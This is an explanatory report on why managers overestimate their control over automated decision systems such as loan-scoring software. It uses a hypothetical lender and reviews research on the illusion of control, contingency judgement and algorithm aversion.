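# The illusion of control over automated decision systems: why managers overestimate how well they can steer them

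## What control over an automated decision system consists of

An automated decision system is software that makes, recommends or carries out decisions for an organisation. Banks use them to approve loans, retailers to set prices, employers to screen applicants and insurers to sort claims. Some are scoring formulas with a dozen inputs. Others are AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps, using tools and taking actions on their own. An agent at a bank might ask a loan applicant for a missing payslip, read the reply and complete the file.

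The manager responsible for an automated decision system usually has some belief about how far they can steer it. Psychologists call it an illusion of control when people overestimate their influence. Finding out whether a manager has this illusion requires comparing how much their actions change what the system does with how much they think they do.

Governments define "automated decision" differently. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers anything from fixed rules to advanced AI, including software that only gives an officer a score or a recommendation. California's rule is narrower. According to a law firm's summary, Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, it applies only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A system is therefore out of scope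 if a reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses it and has authority to change the decision. The Canadian definition suits this report better, because managers can overestimate their control over a score that staff always follow as much as over a decision that no one reviews.

### A lender with 10,000 applications a week

A hypothetical consumer lender uses a vendor-built system to decide 10,000 loan applications a week. The system scores each application by estimating how likely the applicant is to repay, then compares the score with a cutoff. In 9,000 cases the result takes effect without human review. The other 1,000 applications have scores close to the cutoff, so an underwriter, an employee who assesses credit risk, sees the system's recommendation and accepts or changes it. The lender calls a loan bad if the borrower falls 90 days behind on payments.

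According to *Credit Card Lending*, a US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency handbook for examiners, most large retail lenders let software approve applicants with high scores and reject those with low scores, and have people review the "gray zone" in between. An account usually counts as bad once it is more than 60 or 90 days overdue. Many scoring models predict behaviour over 24 to 36 months, so lenders using them wait two or three years to learn how their decisions turned out.

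### Four ways of acting on the system

A manager at the lender can choose the system's objective and data, change its settings or instructions, override it in single cases, or monitor it and stop it, but having these options is not enough. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a person needs to reduce the risks of a system they supervise: causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation and of what an intervention would do, self-control (including the ability to stay attentive), and intentions that fit the role. In practice, a manager needs authority, information, skill, time and an action that has some effect on the outcome, and can have access to the system while lacking any of these.

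The choice of objective and data has the widest effect because it shapes all 10,000 decisions. Managers decide what the score should predict and which past loans the developers should use. If they define "bad" as 90 days late, the system will rank applicants by lateness. It will rank them by profit, or by whether the repayments leave them short of rent, only if somebody builds those things into the target. The choice works only if managers can define what they want in measurable terms, the records contain it and future applicants resemble past ones. Managers also need to revisit it, because scoring models get worse at separating good risks from bad as consumer behaviour, the economy and the products change, according to the OCC. They may also lack the authority to make the choice. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that vendors sometimes keep their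 code, data and method to themselves. In those cases, the lender has bought a system whose objective someone else chose.

Settings are the values that people can still change once the developers have finished, such as the cutoff, the width of the borderline band, and the maximum loan. For an AI agent, written instructions and permissions serve the same purpose. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, treat this as control exercised in advance. Their example is a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to correct, though a person can set its sensitivity beforehand. They expect this kind of control to remain workable for AI agents that act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to correct individual actions.

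A manager who sets a cutoff needs to know what moving it does. In a worked example from the OCC, 8 per cent of borrowers fall behind at some point if the bank lends to all 2,500. With a cutoff of 200 on its own score, the bank lends to 1,500, and 5.7 per cent fall behind. With a cutoff of 220, it lends to 1,000, and 4.8 per cent fall behind. Raising the cutoff lowers the share of late payers only by reducing the number of loans. The bank can also use a credit bureau's score to replace some of the riskier borrowers above the cutoff with safer ones below it. It then still makes 1,500 loans, but only 5.1 per cent of borrowers fall behind, a result that no cutoff on the bank's own score alone could produce.

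An override is a human decision that replaces the system's decision or recommendation in a particular case. The lender can refuse an applicant who passed the cutoff (bankers call this a high-side override) or lend to one who failed it (a low-side override). A person who reviews or approves individual decisions is called a human in the loop. That phrase can obscure whether a decision needs the person's approval to take effect, which Baum and Laux call a "gate", or takes effect unless the person stops it, which they call a "switch". An underwriter who must sign a borderline loan before it goes out is a gate, while a supervisor who has an hour to cancel an automatic approval is a switch.

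An override helps only if the reviewer has access to information the score leaves out, such as a new job or a forged payslip, enough time to find it, and the ability to tell a wrong decision from a right one. Loans that staff approve below the cutoff often perform worse than loans above it, according to the OCC. Because the score already predicts this, it is fairer to compare those loans with loans to borrowers who only just passed, as the OCC also recommends. Overrides may also affect only a small share of decisions. If underwriters review 1,000 of the week's 10,000 cases and change 50, they alter 0.5% of that week's decisions.

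Monitoring means watching figures for the system as a whole, such as approval rates, the mix of applicants or early arrears. It can expose faults that no single case reveals. It needs a signal that arrives in time, a person who can read it and someone with the standing to act on it. Full results take years, so lenders can set early benchmarks, which in the OCC's examples range from 3 to 18 months. In non-binding guidance that excludes generative AI and AI agents, the Federal Reserve says the people who challenge a model should have expertise, independence and enough influence in the organisation to bring about change. OCC (1997) reported that examiners had found bank staff who lacked the training to monitor scoring models, and information systems that hindered tracking. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) has since rescinded that bulletin, so its findings are evidence only about banks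 in the 1990s.

Stopping the system requires a fallback. A lender with enough underwriters for 1,000 cases a week cannot switch off the software that handles the other 9,000 without turning most of its applicants away. Sterz and colleagues use "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to give influence, such as a stop button that does not work. A working stop button is close to a pseudo-option if the organization has no other way to handle the cases.

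Human oversight means the arrangements by which people monitor, correct or stop an automated system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides it into several layers. A radiologist who corrects one AI-generated report is overseeing in real time, a designer who sees accuracy drift over many cases and retrains the system is influencing later decisions, and a compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts. The paper counts a human in the loop as one form of oversight. Baum and Laux would disagree, because they consider an underwriter whose signature the process requires to be part of the process that somebody else has to oversee. Their concern applies even under the broader definition, since a firm that treats its reviewers as the safeguard may have nobody checking the reviewers.

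### Formal authority, actual control and perceived control

The head of lending has the right to reverse any of the 10,000 decisions. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call such a right formal authority and contrast it with real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model the gap between the two comes from information. A superior learns what the options are worth with probability E, and then picks her favourite, which is worth B. If she learns nothing, she approves whatever her subordinate proposes, because overruling him blind would risk something worse. He has a proposal with probability e, and on average it gives her a fraction α of B. Her expected return, before the cost of learning, is

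E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

In this example, the head of lending is the superior and the software is the subordinate. Suppose that B is 100, that the system always has a recommendation (e = 1) and that its recommendations are worth 70 per cent of the best choice (α = 0.7). If she never looks at a case, she gets 70. If she informs herself about 2 per cent of cases, or 200 a week, she gets 2 + 68.6 = 70.6. Her right to overrule every recommendation has added only 0.6, even though she has behaved sensibly. Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority downwards, and a high-volume lender has plenty of both. The part of their model about information applies to software, but the part about motivation does not, because their subordinate is a person with his own interests who works harder when the boss is less likely to overrule him, and a scoring formula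 has no such motive.

Actual control over software is the difference a person's actions make to what the system does and to the outcome. A person can change the system's decisions without changing the outcome. If the applicants an underwriter blocks would have defaulted as often as those she lets through, she has changed who gets credit but not the default rate. The number of interventions doesn't measure actual control either. A supervisor who watches and rightly leaves things alone makes no difference to today's decisions, as Baum and Laux point out, but he would have prevented a faulty one. A week without overrides is therefore compatible with good control or with none, and someone has to see what happens when the system is wrong to find out which it was.

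Perceived control is how much difference a person believes those actions make. The encyclopedia entry *Control, Perceived* divides this belief into contingency (whether the outcome depends on anything a person could do) and competence (whether that person is able to do it). *A guide to constructs of control* (Skinner, 1996), a review of more than 100 terms, separates agents, means and ends. It also separates objective control, subjective control and the experience of control. The head of lending may be right that she can move the cutoff (the link between agent and means) but wrong about what ten points will do to defaults (the link between means and ends). When she moves it and sees the approval rate shift the same afternoon, she has a vivid experience of control, however the loans turn out.

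### What would show an illusion

*The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) named the phenomenon and defined it as an "expectancy of a personal success probability inappropriately higher than the objective probability would ...". Langer's experiments used games of chance, where players had no influence on the result. Taken literally, the definition covers how likely people think they are to succeed, but not what they think causes the success. A head of lending who expects few defaults because the economy is booming may be too optimistic, but she is not overestimating her own control. A colleague may expect a very bad year and still overestimate his control, by believing that only his overrides will keep it from being worse.

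For managers and software, it is more useful to define the illusion of control broadly, as perceived control that exceeds actual control, whether actual control is small or absent. Few managers have no control at all. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, observe that poker players and stock traders overrate their skill, but decline to call this categorically illusory because skill does affect the results. Under the broader definition, the overestimate counts as an illusion, and the interesting question is how large it is. Gaube and colleagues also write of an illusion of human control, meaning badly designed oversight that gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. This is a fault in how the oversight is set up, and the people involved may know they are powerless.

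Evidence for an illusion of control requires measuring both how much people believe an action affects an outcome and how much it actually does, using the same people, action and outcome. Neither a survey in which executives say they are confident nor an audit in which reviewers miss errors is enough, because each provides only one of these measures. Behavior is also a poor measure of belief. Someone who refuses to swap a lottery ticket may think it is more likely to win or, as Clark and Wohl note, may just fear regretting having given away a winner.

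Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock (2023), in *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios*, designed a study around both measures. They gave almost 500 students scenarios with two to five options. Each option stood for a period of time of unknown length, and the aim was to get a short one. In some scenarios all the options were the same, so choosing made no difference; in others they differed. The researchers then compared the students' perceptions of control with a graded measure of how much difference the choice could make. Their set-up also shows how the wording of questions about control can mislead. When the periods differ but nobody knows which is short, the choice affects the outcome, but the chooser cannot deliberately pick a short period.

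The lender could run its own test. It would first ask the underwriters how many bad loans they prevent for every 100 applicants they turn down after the system has passed them. It would then lend to a random half of those applicants anyway and count how many of the loans go bad. If 10 per 100 do, underwriters who said 30 have overestimated their effect threefold, while those who said 5 have underestimated it. If the borderline applicants they approved also go bad at a rate of 10 per 100, the underwriters are only lending less, not picking out the worse risks. The test would require the lender to make loans that its staff wanted to refuse and wait up to three years for the results.

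A test of whether people overestimate their control should include people with a good deal of control as well as people with little. Someone with no control cannot underestimate it on a scale that starts at zero, so careless answers alone would look like an illusion of control.

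## How people judge whether their actions have an effect

To tell whether an action makes a difference, a person has to compare how often the outcome follows the action with how often it happens anyway. Psychologists call the gap between those two rates the contingency and write it as ΔP ("delta P"):

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

P(outcome | action) is the probability of the outcome when the person acts. ΔP is 1 when the outcome always follows the action and never occurs without it. It is 0 when the action does not change the probability of the outcome, and negative when the action makes the outcome less likely.

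Suppose the lender's managers have a weekly target for the share of new borrowers who make their first payment on time. They intervene in 80 of 100 weeks, by moving the cutoff or overriding a batch of decisions, and leave the system alone in the other 20.

| | Target met | Target missed | Share met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers intervened | 64 weeks | 16 weeks | 80% |
| Managers did nothing | 16 weeks | 4 weeks | 80% |

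The managers hit the target in 64 of the 80 weeks when they intervened and in 16 of the 20 weeks when they did nothing. Both rates are 0.8, so ΔP, the difference between them, is zero. The managers are likely to remember the 64 weeks when they intervened and hit the target, but that number is large only because they intervened often and the target was easy to reach.

A more careful manager might add the 64 weeks of acting and succeeding to the 4 weeks of not acting and failing, and count 68 weeks as evidence that intervening works and 32 as evidence against it. This looks convincing but is wrong. Jenkins and Ward (1965) pointed out in *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes* that this way of counting misleads people when the action and the outcome are both common. People need to compare the success rate when they act with the success rate when they don't.

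People who act at nearly every opportunity have little chance to compare the results of acting with the results of not acting. *Dysphoric Mood States are Related to Sensitivity to Temporal Changes in Contingency* gives the example of someone who acts on 18 of 20 opportunities. That person sees only two cases of what happens without the action, and someone who acts every time sees none.

Even a correct ΔP can mislead if the weeks differ in difficulty. If managers step in mainly in difficult weeks, when they would otherwise have met the target only 60 per cent of the time, they have raised their success rate by 20 points, but the table doesn't show it. With only 80 weeks of one kind and 20 of the other, an intervention that does nothing can also by chance produce a ΔP as far from zero as 0.2, in either direction.

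### People rate their control by how often they succeed

Jenkins and Ward tested how well people make this comparison. On each trial, a telephone company employee pressed one of two buttons, and a panel lit up with either "score" or "no score". Each employee worked through five problems of 60 trials and, after each problem, rated their control over the lights from 0 to 100. The researchers had explained that zero might be the right answer. Ten people were asked to score as often as possible, and their median ratings were as follows.

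| Chance of scoring with one button | Chance with the other button | ΔP | Median rating of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 13% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 20 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 72.5 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.3 | 55 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 55 |

The highest rating went to a problem in which the score light came on most of the time even though the buttons had no effect. Another 13 people had to produce a circle or a square on demand, and their ratings also rose with their successes. Each of the 23 people in the two groups had a partner who only watched. Across all 46 people, ratings had a correlation of .70 with the number of successes. When Jenkins and Ward held successes constant, ratings had no significant relation to how much the buttons affected the outcome.

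People who wrote down every trial made the same mistake, and so did the spectators, so neither poor memory nor being caught up in the task explains it. In a later experiment, the researchers gave students a finished table of results, much like the one for the lender above. The students gave a median rating of 77 to a table with 48 successes and a ΔP of zero, but only 50 to one with 40 successes and a ΔP of 0.7.

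To test whether people simply use the word "control" to mean getting what they want, Jenkins and Ward asked 32 students how often they could produce a light and how often someone tossing a coin would produce it, or how far they could change the result by trying for the opposite. Those estimates also had no relation to the actual contingency, so the students did not privately know the right answer. The researchers trained some students by showing them a problem with frequent successes and telling them that they had no control over it. These students stopped equating success with control, but their judgments became no more accurate.

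One of Jenkins and Ward's questionnaire items is especially relevant to managers who always intervene. It asked how much control a person has if they make the same response on every trial and get the same outcome every time. Nobody could know, because nobody has seen what happens when the person responds differently. Of 102 participants, 49 answered "complete control" and only 30 answered "uncertain".

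According to *Investigating the sense of agency and its relation to subclinical traits*, several later experiments, in the 1980s and early 1990s, found that people's ratings of control did follow contingency, meaning how much their actions changed the chance of an outcome. Shanks and Dickinson, for example, kept the chance of an outcome after a button press at 85 per cent and varied its chance without a press. The more likely the outcome was without a press, the less control people said they had. Their participants could press or not press, whereas those of Jenkins and Ward had to choose between two buttons. Jenkins and Ward had suspected that people would judge better when the alternative to acting was doing nothing.

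However, later studies have still found an effect of frequent success. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* reports that people notice quite small changes in ΔP, the difference an action makes to the probability of an outcome. Yet when ΔP is zero, they still report more control if the outcome is common than if it is rare. Researchers call this the outcome density effect. *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade* found it again in two experiments with a light bulb. People whose bulb lit up more often rated their control higher, and those who felt more control continued for longer as the rewards shrank.

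Some of this error may come from a reasonable reading of limited evidence. In the experiments reported in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, people often said they had controlled events that they had not influenced, but they tended to do so when their actions and the events had happened to coincide. Simulations showed that sensitivity to such coincidences was enough to produce the illusion without any further bias. The lender's managers could easily be misled in the same way. If ΔP is 0.15 over 100 weeks by chance, they have grounds for thinking their interventions work, though they will be mistaken.

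### Lotteries, skill cues and the control heuristic

Langer instead thought that people confuse chance with skill when a game of chance has features that normally go with skill: choice, involvement, competition and familiarity with the material. Researchers call these features skill cues.

In Langer's best-known experiment, which Clark and Wohl describe, office workers bought a $1 lottery ticket with a picture of a football player on it. Twenty-seven picked their own ticket, and 26 got one from the experimenter, who matched it to a ticket somebody else had picked. Just before the draw, Langer offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. In another experiment, she varied involvement by having some people learn their three lottery numbers one at a time over several days and others learn all three at once. She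 then let them swap their ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. In the group that learned the numbers over several days, 64 per cent kept the original ticket, compared with 32 per cent of the rest. People in that group also said they were more confident of winning, so their reluctance to trade is not the only evidence.

Skill cues do not explain why the score light matters so much in a bare laboratory task. In 1998 Thompson and colleagues proposed that people judge their control with a shortcut, the control heuristic. People conclude that they controlled an outcome if they intended it and see a connection between it and their action. The connection can be as slight as the outcome following the action. The shortcut does not require them to estimate what would have happened without the action, which is the half of ΔP that people find harder to obtain.

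The heuristic also explains why frequent success increases people's sense of control, since each success is another time the intended result followed the action. *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events Can Alter How We Experience Those Events* illustrates this with a person who presses keys to make a happy face appear. Even when the keys have no effect, the person will report having had control if the face appears 75 per cent of the time, but little or none if it appears 25 per cent of the time.

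People often judge that they caused an outcome when they intended it and it followed their action. In everyday life this usually works. Jenkins and Ward noted that chairs seldom move unless someone pushes them and lights seldom come on unless someone flips the switch, so people can often assume that nothing would have happened without them. Many of their participants seemed to carry this assumption into the experiment. Even when the buttons did nothing and only 8 of 60 trials produced a score, almost half claimed some control. For a lender the assumption is badly wrong, because most borrowers repay no matter who approves their loans. An underwriter who approves 100 borderline loans, intending each to be repaid, and sees 90 repaid may therefore overestimate their own effect.

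### The traders

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public, and the stakes were trivial. Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues (2003), in *Trading on illusions*, instead tested 107 traders from four organisations in London's financial district. *Illusion of Control* (De Palma, 2007) reproduces a Bloomberg column that describes the task. Each trader watched a line on a screen that started at zero and moved up or down every half-second for 50 seconds. The researchers told the traders to push the line as high as they could and said that the Z, X and C keys might affect it, but the keys did nothing. When asked afterwards how much influence they'd had, some traders recognised that the computer had fixed the line in advance, while others were sure they had controlled it completely.

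Traders who claimed more influence tended to earn less and get lower ratings from their managers. In a passage quoted in the column, the researchers report a link between claimed influence and both total pay and the profits of the trader's desk, but no link with risk management, analytical ability or people skills.

The correlation between traders' inflated sense of control and their poor performance has more than one possible explanation. Overestimating their control may make traders slow to learn from bad results, as Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues would expect. Or people who are poor at reading noisy feedback may do badly both at trading and at the study's task. The study does establish that experienced professionals vary a great deal in how readily they take credit for random movement, even in a field where results matter and arrive daily.

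### Does choosing create the illusion?

Langer's lottery result became a textbook finding, but other researchers had trouble reproducing it. According to Clark and Wohl, Ladouceur and colleagues struggled to find her effects on confidence and betting in simple coin and dice games. In 1995, Kühberger, Perner and colleagues reported four failed replications, which a statistics blog discussed in *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015).

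In the largest test, *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people. They had expected to confirm the effect, and they preregistered the experiments, which means they published their analysis plans before collecting the data. Besides the possible role of regret, they saw another weakness in Langer's evidence. Her tickets had football players on them, so people who chose their ticket may have asked for more money because they had picked a player they liked.

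In the first nine experiments, some people chose their own lottery numbers, colours or chocolates and others got them at random. Choosing made no difference. On a nine-point scale, people who picked their own numbers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 and the others rated theirs at 5.45. When they could bet part of a 50-cent bonus on a die roll, both groups bet 21 cents.

A null result like this might mean only that the questions were not sensitive enough to detect an effect. To check, Klusowski and colleagues ran a lottery in which some people saw that the numbers had different odds of winning, from 10 to 60 per cent. Among these people, those who could choose their number bet 25 cents on average, compared with 20 cents for those who could not. When the odds were equal, both groups bet 18 cents. Having a choice therefore raised people's bets when it could improve their odds.

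In four more experiments, the researchers hid a prize in one of several identical boxes and asked participants how likely their own box was to contain it. This time, choosing the box did affect the estimates. With three boxes, people who chose their box gave it a 35.6 per cent chance on average, while people who were given a box put the chance at 32.1 per cent. About three-quarters of the participants gave the right answer, so the whole difference came from a minority.

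People who choose a box can look more confident on average than people who are given one, even if choosing changes nobody's beliefs. Suppose some players think from the start that the middle box is lucky. Given a choice, they take it and rate it highly. If someone hands out boxes at random, most of these players get a different one. Klusowski and colleagues tested this explanation in their last two experiments by asking some people for probabilities before they had a box. A third of all participants in one experiment, and about a quarter in the other, rated the boxes unequally, although the instructions said that the chances were the same. People who had already chosen did not rate their favourite box any higher than people who had yet to choose.

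Clark and Wohl accept that the act of choosing changes very little, but wonder whether this is a straw man. Lottery players pick birthdays, or avoid 1-2-3-4-5-6, because they already have beliefs about those numbers, and choosing lets them act on those beliefs. Clark and Wohl add that Klusowski and colleagues did not specifically recruit gamblers. When Ladouceur's team asked gamblers to think aloud while playing, most of what the gamblers said about the game was mistaken. Klusowski and colleagues also did not test the other skill cues (involvement, competition and familiarity), so these may still have the effect Langer claimed.

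The same selection problem arises with managers. A head of lending who says she can steer a vendor's system well may have chosen that vendor because she already believed this. A survey taken after the purchase cannot show whether her belief led to the choice or resulted from it.

### What the other evidence adds

Stefan and David (2013), in *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, pooled the results of many experiments and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.49 to 0.75. With an effect of that size, the average person in the condition meant to raise perceived control would score higher than roughly 73 per cent of the comparison group. Stefan and David warn that the experimenters measured such different things that they may not all have been studying the same phenomenon. The average is probably too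 high, because journals tend to publish positive results and it predates the large preregistered tests.

Evidence that early success increases people's sense of control has held up better than evidence that choice does. In 1975, Langer and Roth had people predict coin tosses and rigged the feedback so that everyone was right half the time. Those whose correct guesses came mostly at the start thought they were better at predicting the tosses. Eben, Chen and colleagues, in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, repeated this online in 2022 with a preregistered plan and found the effect again, though it was smaller than they expected. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a database of replications, also lists a follow-up by the same team with mixed results. Ejova, Navarro and Delfabbro (2013) had already observed, in *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and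 on remembered success-frequency*, that studies disagreed about how the order of successes matters. An early run of good results probably raises people's sense of control, but it would be unwise to rely on a particular size for the effect.

### Underestimating control

Nearly all of these experiments gave people no control over the result, so nobody could underestimate it. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, studied people who had some control. Collins (2016), in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes their task. Participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen, and how often the click worked varied. People overestimated their control when the click worked 0 or 15 per cent of the time, underestimated it when the click worked 85 per cent of the time, and were accurate when it worked every time. Across three studies,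 Gino and colleagues found that people with a great deal of control underestimated it.

Their explanation is that people estimate control imperfectly, which does not require them to want to feel powerful. Someone who is unsure what she has seen might give half the weight to the evidence and half to the middle of the scale, 50 per cent. She would then estimate her control at 32.5 per cent when it is actually 15, and at 67.5 per cent when it is actually 85. This sketch fails at 100 per cent, where she would say 75, because she has no reason to be unsure when every click works.

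Moore states on Many Co-Authors' page *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, which records where the data came from, that he never had the raw data and that Gino handled all the data files. He has since completed a preregistered replication of one of the three studies, which largely reproduced the original result. The finding is therefore more secure than it would be from the 2011 paper alone, though the other two studies still need preregistered replications.

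### Managers with partial control

If Gino and colleagues are right, warning all managers that they overestimate their control would be bad advice for some, because the direction of the error should depend on what the manager is doing. At the lender, overriding a few dozen borderline cases makes little difference to total defaults, so managers have plenty of room to overestimate its effect. Deciding what the system should predict makes a large difference, which managers may underestimate because they make that decision once and don't see a series of successes afterwards that they can credit to it.

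An AI agent could produce the same mistake. Suppose a manager writes an instruction that changes the agent's behaviour as intended in 85 per cent of cases. Because the failures stand out, she may conclude that the instruction has little effect and stop trying to improve it. Another manager's instruction makes no difference, but the agent does the right thing 90 per cent of the time anyway, so he concludes that his wording works. None of the experiments described here showed this with managers and AI agents, and clicking a mouse is very different from running a lending business. But the prediction follows from two of the better-supported findings, that people misjudge partial control towards the middle and that they take credit for successes that would have happened anyway.

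Conditions at work are likely to strengthen the second of these errors. Firms keep automated decision systems only if they are usually right, so managers see frequent success whatever they do. Managers also intend the results they get and often act just before those results occur. Some have what-if tools, and researchers have directly tested how these tools affect managers. Holding power also seems to increase people's sense of control.

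Collins thinks that underestimating control could be the more serious error in daily life, and that people might do well to lean towards believing they can get things done. That is reasonable advice when trying takes little effort and failure is obvious, as when a manager is deciding whether to revise an instruction. It is much less suitable when she is deciding whether the firm can rely on her to catch the system's mistakes, because if she overestimates her ability, the firm may go without any other safeguard.

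## Why people want control and settle for a small amount

A manager can want control over a system without believing that she has much of it. The desire for control is a preference for influencing a decision or outcome, whether or not the influence improves it. The illusion of control is a mistaken belief about how much influence she has. Either can lead a manager to insist that people be able to override the system. A head of lending who insists on this because she expects her underwriters to catch bad loans may change her mind if a test shows that they don't. The test gives her no reason to change her mind if she insists because she dislikes leaving the decision to software.

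### What people pay to stay in charge

Economists separate the desire for control from belief in one's own ability by asking people what they believe and then seeing whether they give up money to keep control. In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants looked briefly at logic questions from their own quiz and a partner's, and estimated how likely each of them was to answer correctly. They also chose between bets that paid $20 if they got one of their own questions right and bets that paid $20 if their partner got one of his right. Going by their own estimates, participants would have maximised their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time, but they did so 64.9 per cent of the time. The money they gave up, which the paper calls the control premium, averaged between 8 and 15 per cent of what they could expect to earn from the bets.

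Overconfidence can't explain the gap, because the estimates already include it. The size of the gap is less certain. In an earlier version of the paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) report that people backed themselves 59.9 per cent of the time when their own estimates were on the screen, and 64.9 per cent of the time in a separate group that saw the questions but gave no estimates. Seeing the cost of control in figures may discourage people from paying it. Most people didn't pay for control. Among the 69 participants who chose consistently, by a cautious count, 18 gave up money for control, 6 gave up money to avoid it and 45 did neither.

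*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) used a task closer to management. A "principal" could choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it, or leave both decisions to an "agent" who usually preferred a different project. Effort cost money and raised the chance of success. Before knowing what the agent would do, the principal stated the minimum effort he would have to make for her to delegate.

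In one of the ten games, a principal who kept the decision could expect at most 136 points after subtracting the points she spent on effort. If she delegated, she would get 190 points if the agent's project succeeded and 100 if it failed, so a 40 per cent chance of success was also worth 136 to her. Leaving risk aside, she should have delegated to any agent who offered at least a 40 per cent chance. A principal who held out for 50 per cent required an expected 145 points to give up 136, so she valued the right to decide at 9 points.

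Principals might also be reluctant to delegate because they dislike risk or care what the agent earns. To allow for this, the researchers later asked them to price the gambles their own choices had created, without telling them where the gambles came from. On average, principals valued the gamble from delegating 16.7 per cent more than the gamble from keeping control. They had earlier treated the two as equally attractive, so they must have valued the right to decide enough to make up the difference. About 83 per cent of the 69 principals placed a positive value on that right. When the researchers doubled the stakes, its value roughly doubled, which suggests that it would not become trivial in larger decisions, though even the doubled stakes were small by business standards.

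Bartling and colleagues tested whether an illusion of control could explain the result. They let participants pay to roll the dice that determined their winnings instead of having the experimenter do it. Ninety-one per cent of principals would pay nothing, and willingness to pay was almost unrelated to how much a principal valued the right to decide. People who know that rolling the dice themselves makes no difference may still want to be the one who decides.

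### Two percentiles are enough

People also want to keep control over software because they react badly to its mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people were less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make forecasts, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. The researchers called this reluctance algorithm aversion. It is a problem for any firm that forecasts something uncertain, such as whether borrowers will repay, because even the best available system will often be wrong.

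The same three researchers then looked for a remedy. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants read nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students and predicted the student's percentile on a standardised maths test (the percentage of students who scored lower). They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could also use a statistical model based on the same nine facts, which the researchers told them was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

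Before starting, most participants had to choose between using only their own forecasts and using the model's. The researchers had randomly assigned participants to groups that differed in what they could do with the model's forecasts. A second experiment, run online with smaller payments, varied how far people could adjust each forecast.

| Experiment | What people could do with the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
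|---|---|---|
| First (288 people) | Change nothing | 32% |
| First | Adjust all 20 by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| First | Change 10 of the 20 by any amount | 73% |
| First | Use them freely | No choice to make |
| Second (816 people) | Change nothing | 47% |
| Second | Adjust all 20 by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Second | Adjust all 20 by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Second | Adjust all 20 by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

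People in the free-use group saw every forecast by the model and could submit any number they liked. They moved the forecasts by 8.2 percentiles on average. Those who chose the model when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved them by only 4.7, less than half the limit.

In the second experiment, cutting the permitted change from 10 percentiles to 2 had no detectable effect on how many people chose the model. Yet 2 percentiles is small compared with the model's average error of 17.5. Someone who moved every forecast the full 2 percentiles in the right direction would still be off by about 15.5 on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the forecast and care much less about how much. They didn't test limits below 2 percentiles, and some smaller limit may be too small to matter to people.

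A third experiment tested whether people would tire of the limit once they had worked under it, and they didn't. After ten forecasts, people who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as people who could adjust them freely, and both groups were more satisfied than people who had to accept them unchanged.

These choices are clearer evidence of a desire for control than of an illusion of control. Some participants may have thought that an adjustment of 2 percentiles would improve their results a lot, but others may just have wanted the final number to be partly theirs. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* offers the second explanation for findings like these. The desire also extends to forecasts made by people. In another experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, permission to adjust by 5 percentiles raised the share willing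 to use another person's forecasts from 21 to 41 per cent, and the share willing to use the algorithm's from 46 to 69 per cent.

The main result has held up reasonably well. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, ran a preregistered version with 280 people who forecast hourly bicycle rentals. When people could not change the model's forecasts, 51.1 per cent chose it, compared with 73.9 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bicycles. Showing people how the model worked did not significantly affect their choice. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming algorithm aversion: A comparison between process and outcome control*, replicated the effect only in part.

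The kind of control people get seems to matter more than the amount. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* replicated the finding that people accept an algorithm more readily if they can change its results by a few per cent. Letting them influence the algorithm's design increased their acceptance much less. This preference is awkward for a lender, because managers have the widest effect through design.

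### More confidence, slightly worse forecasts

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave the student-forecasting task to 292 people in Switzerland. Participants chose between an algorithm's estimates and another person's, which the researchers had selected to be almost identical. Some participants had to submit the estimate they received, while others could change it freely. Those who couldn't change the estimate picked the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. Being allowed to change it raised this share by 7 percentage points.

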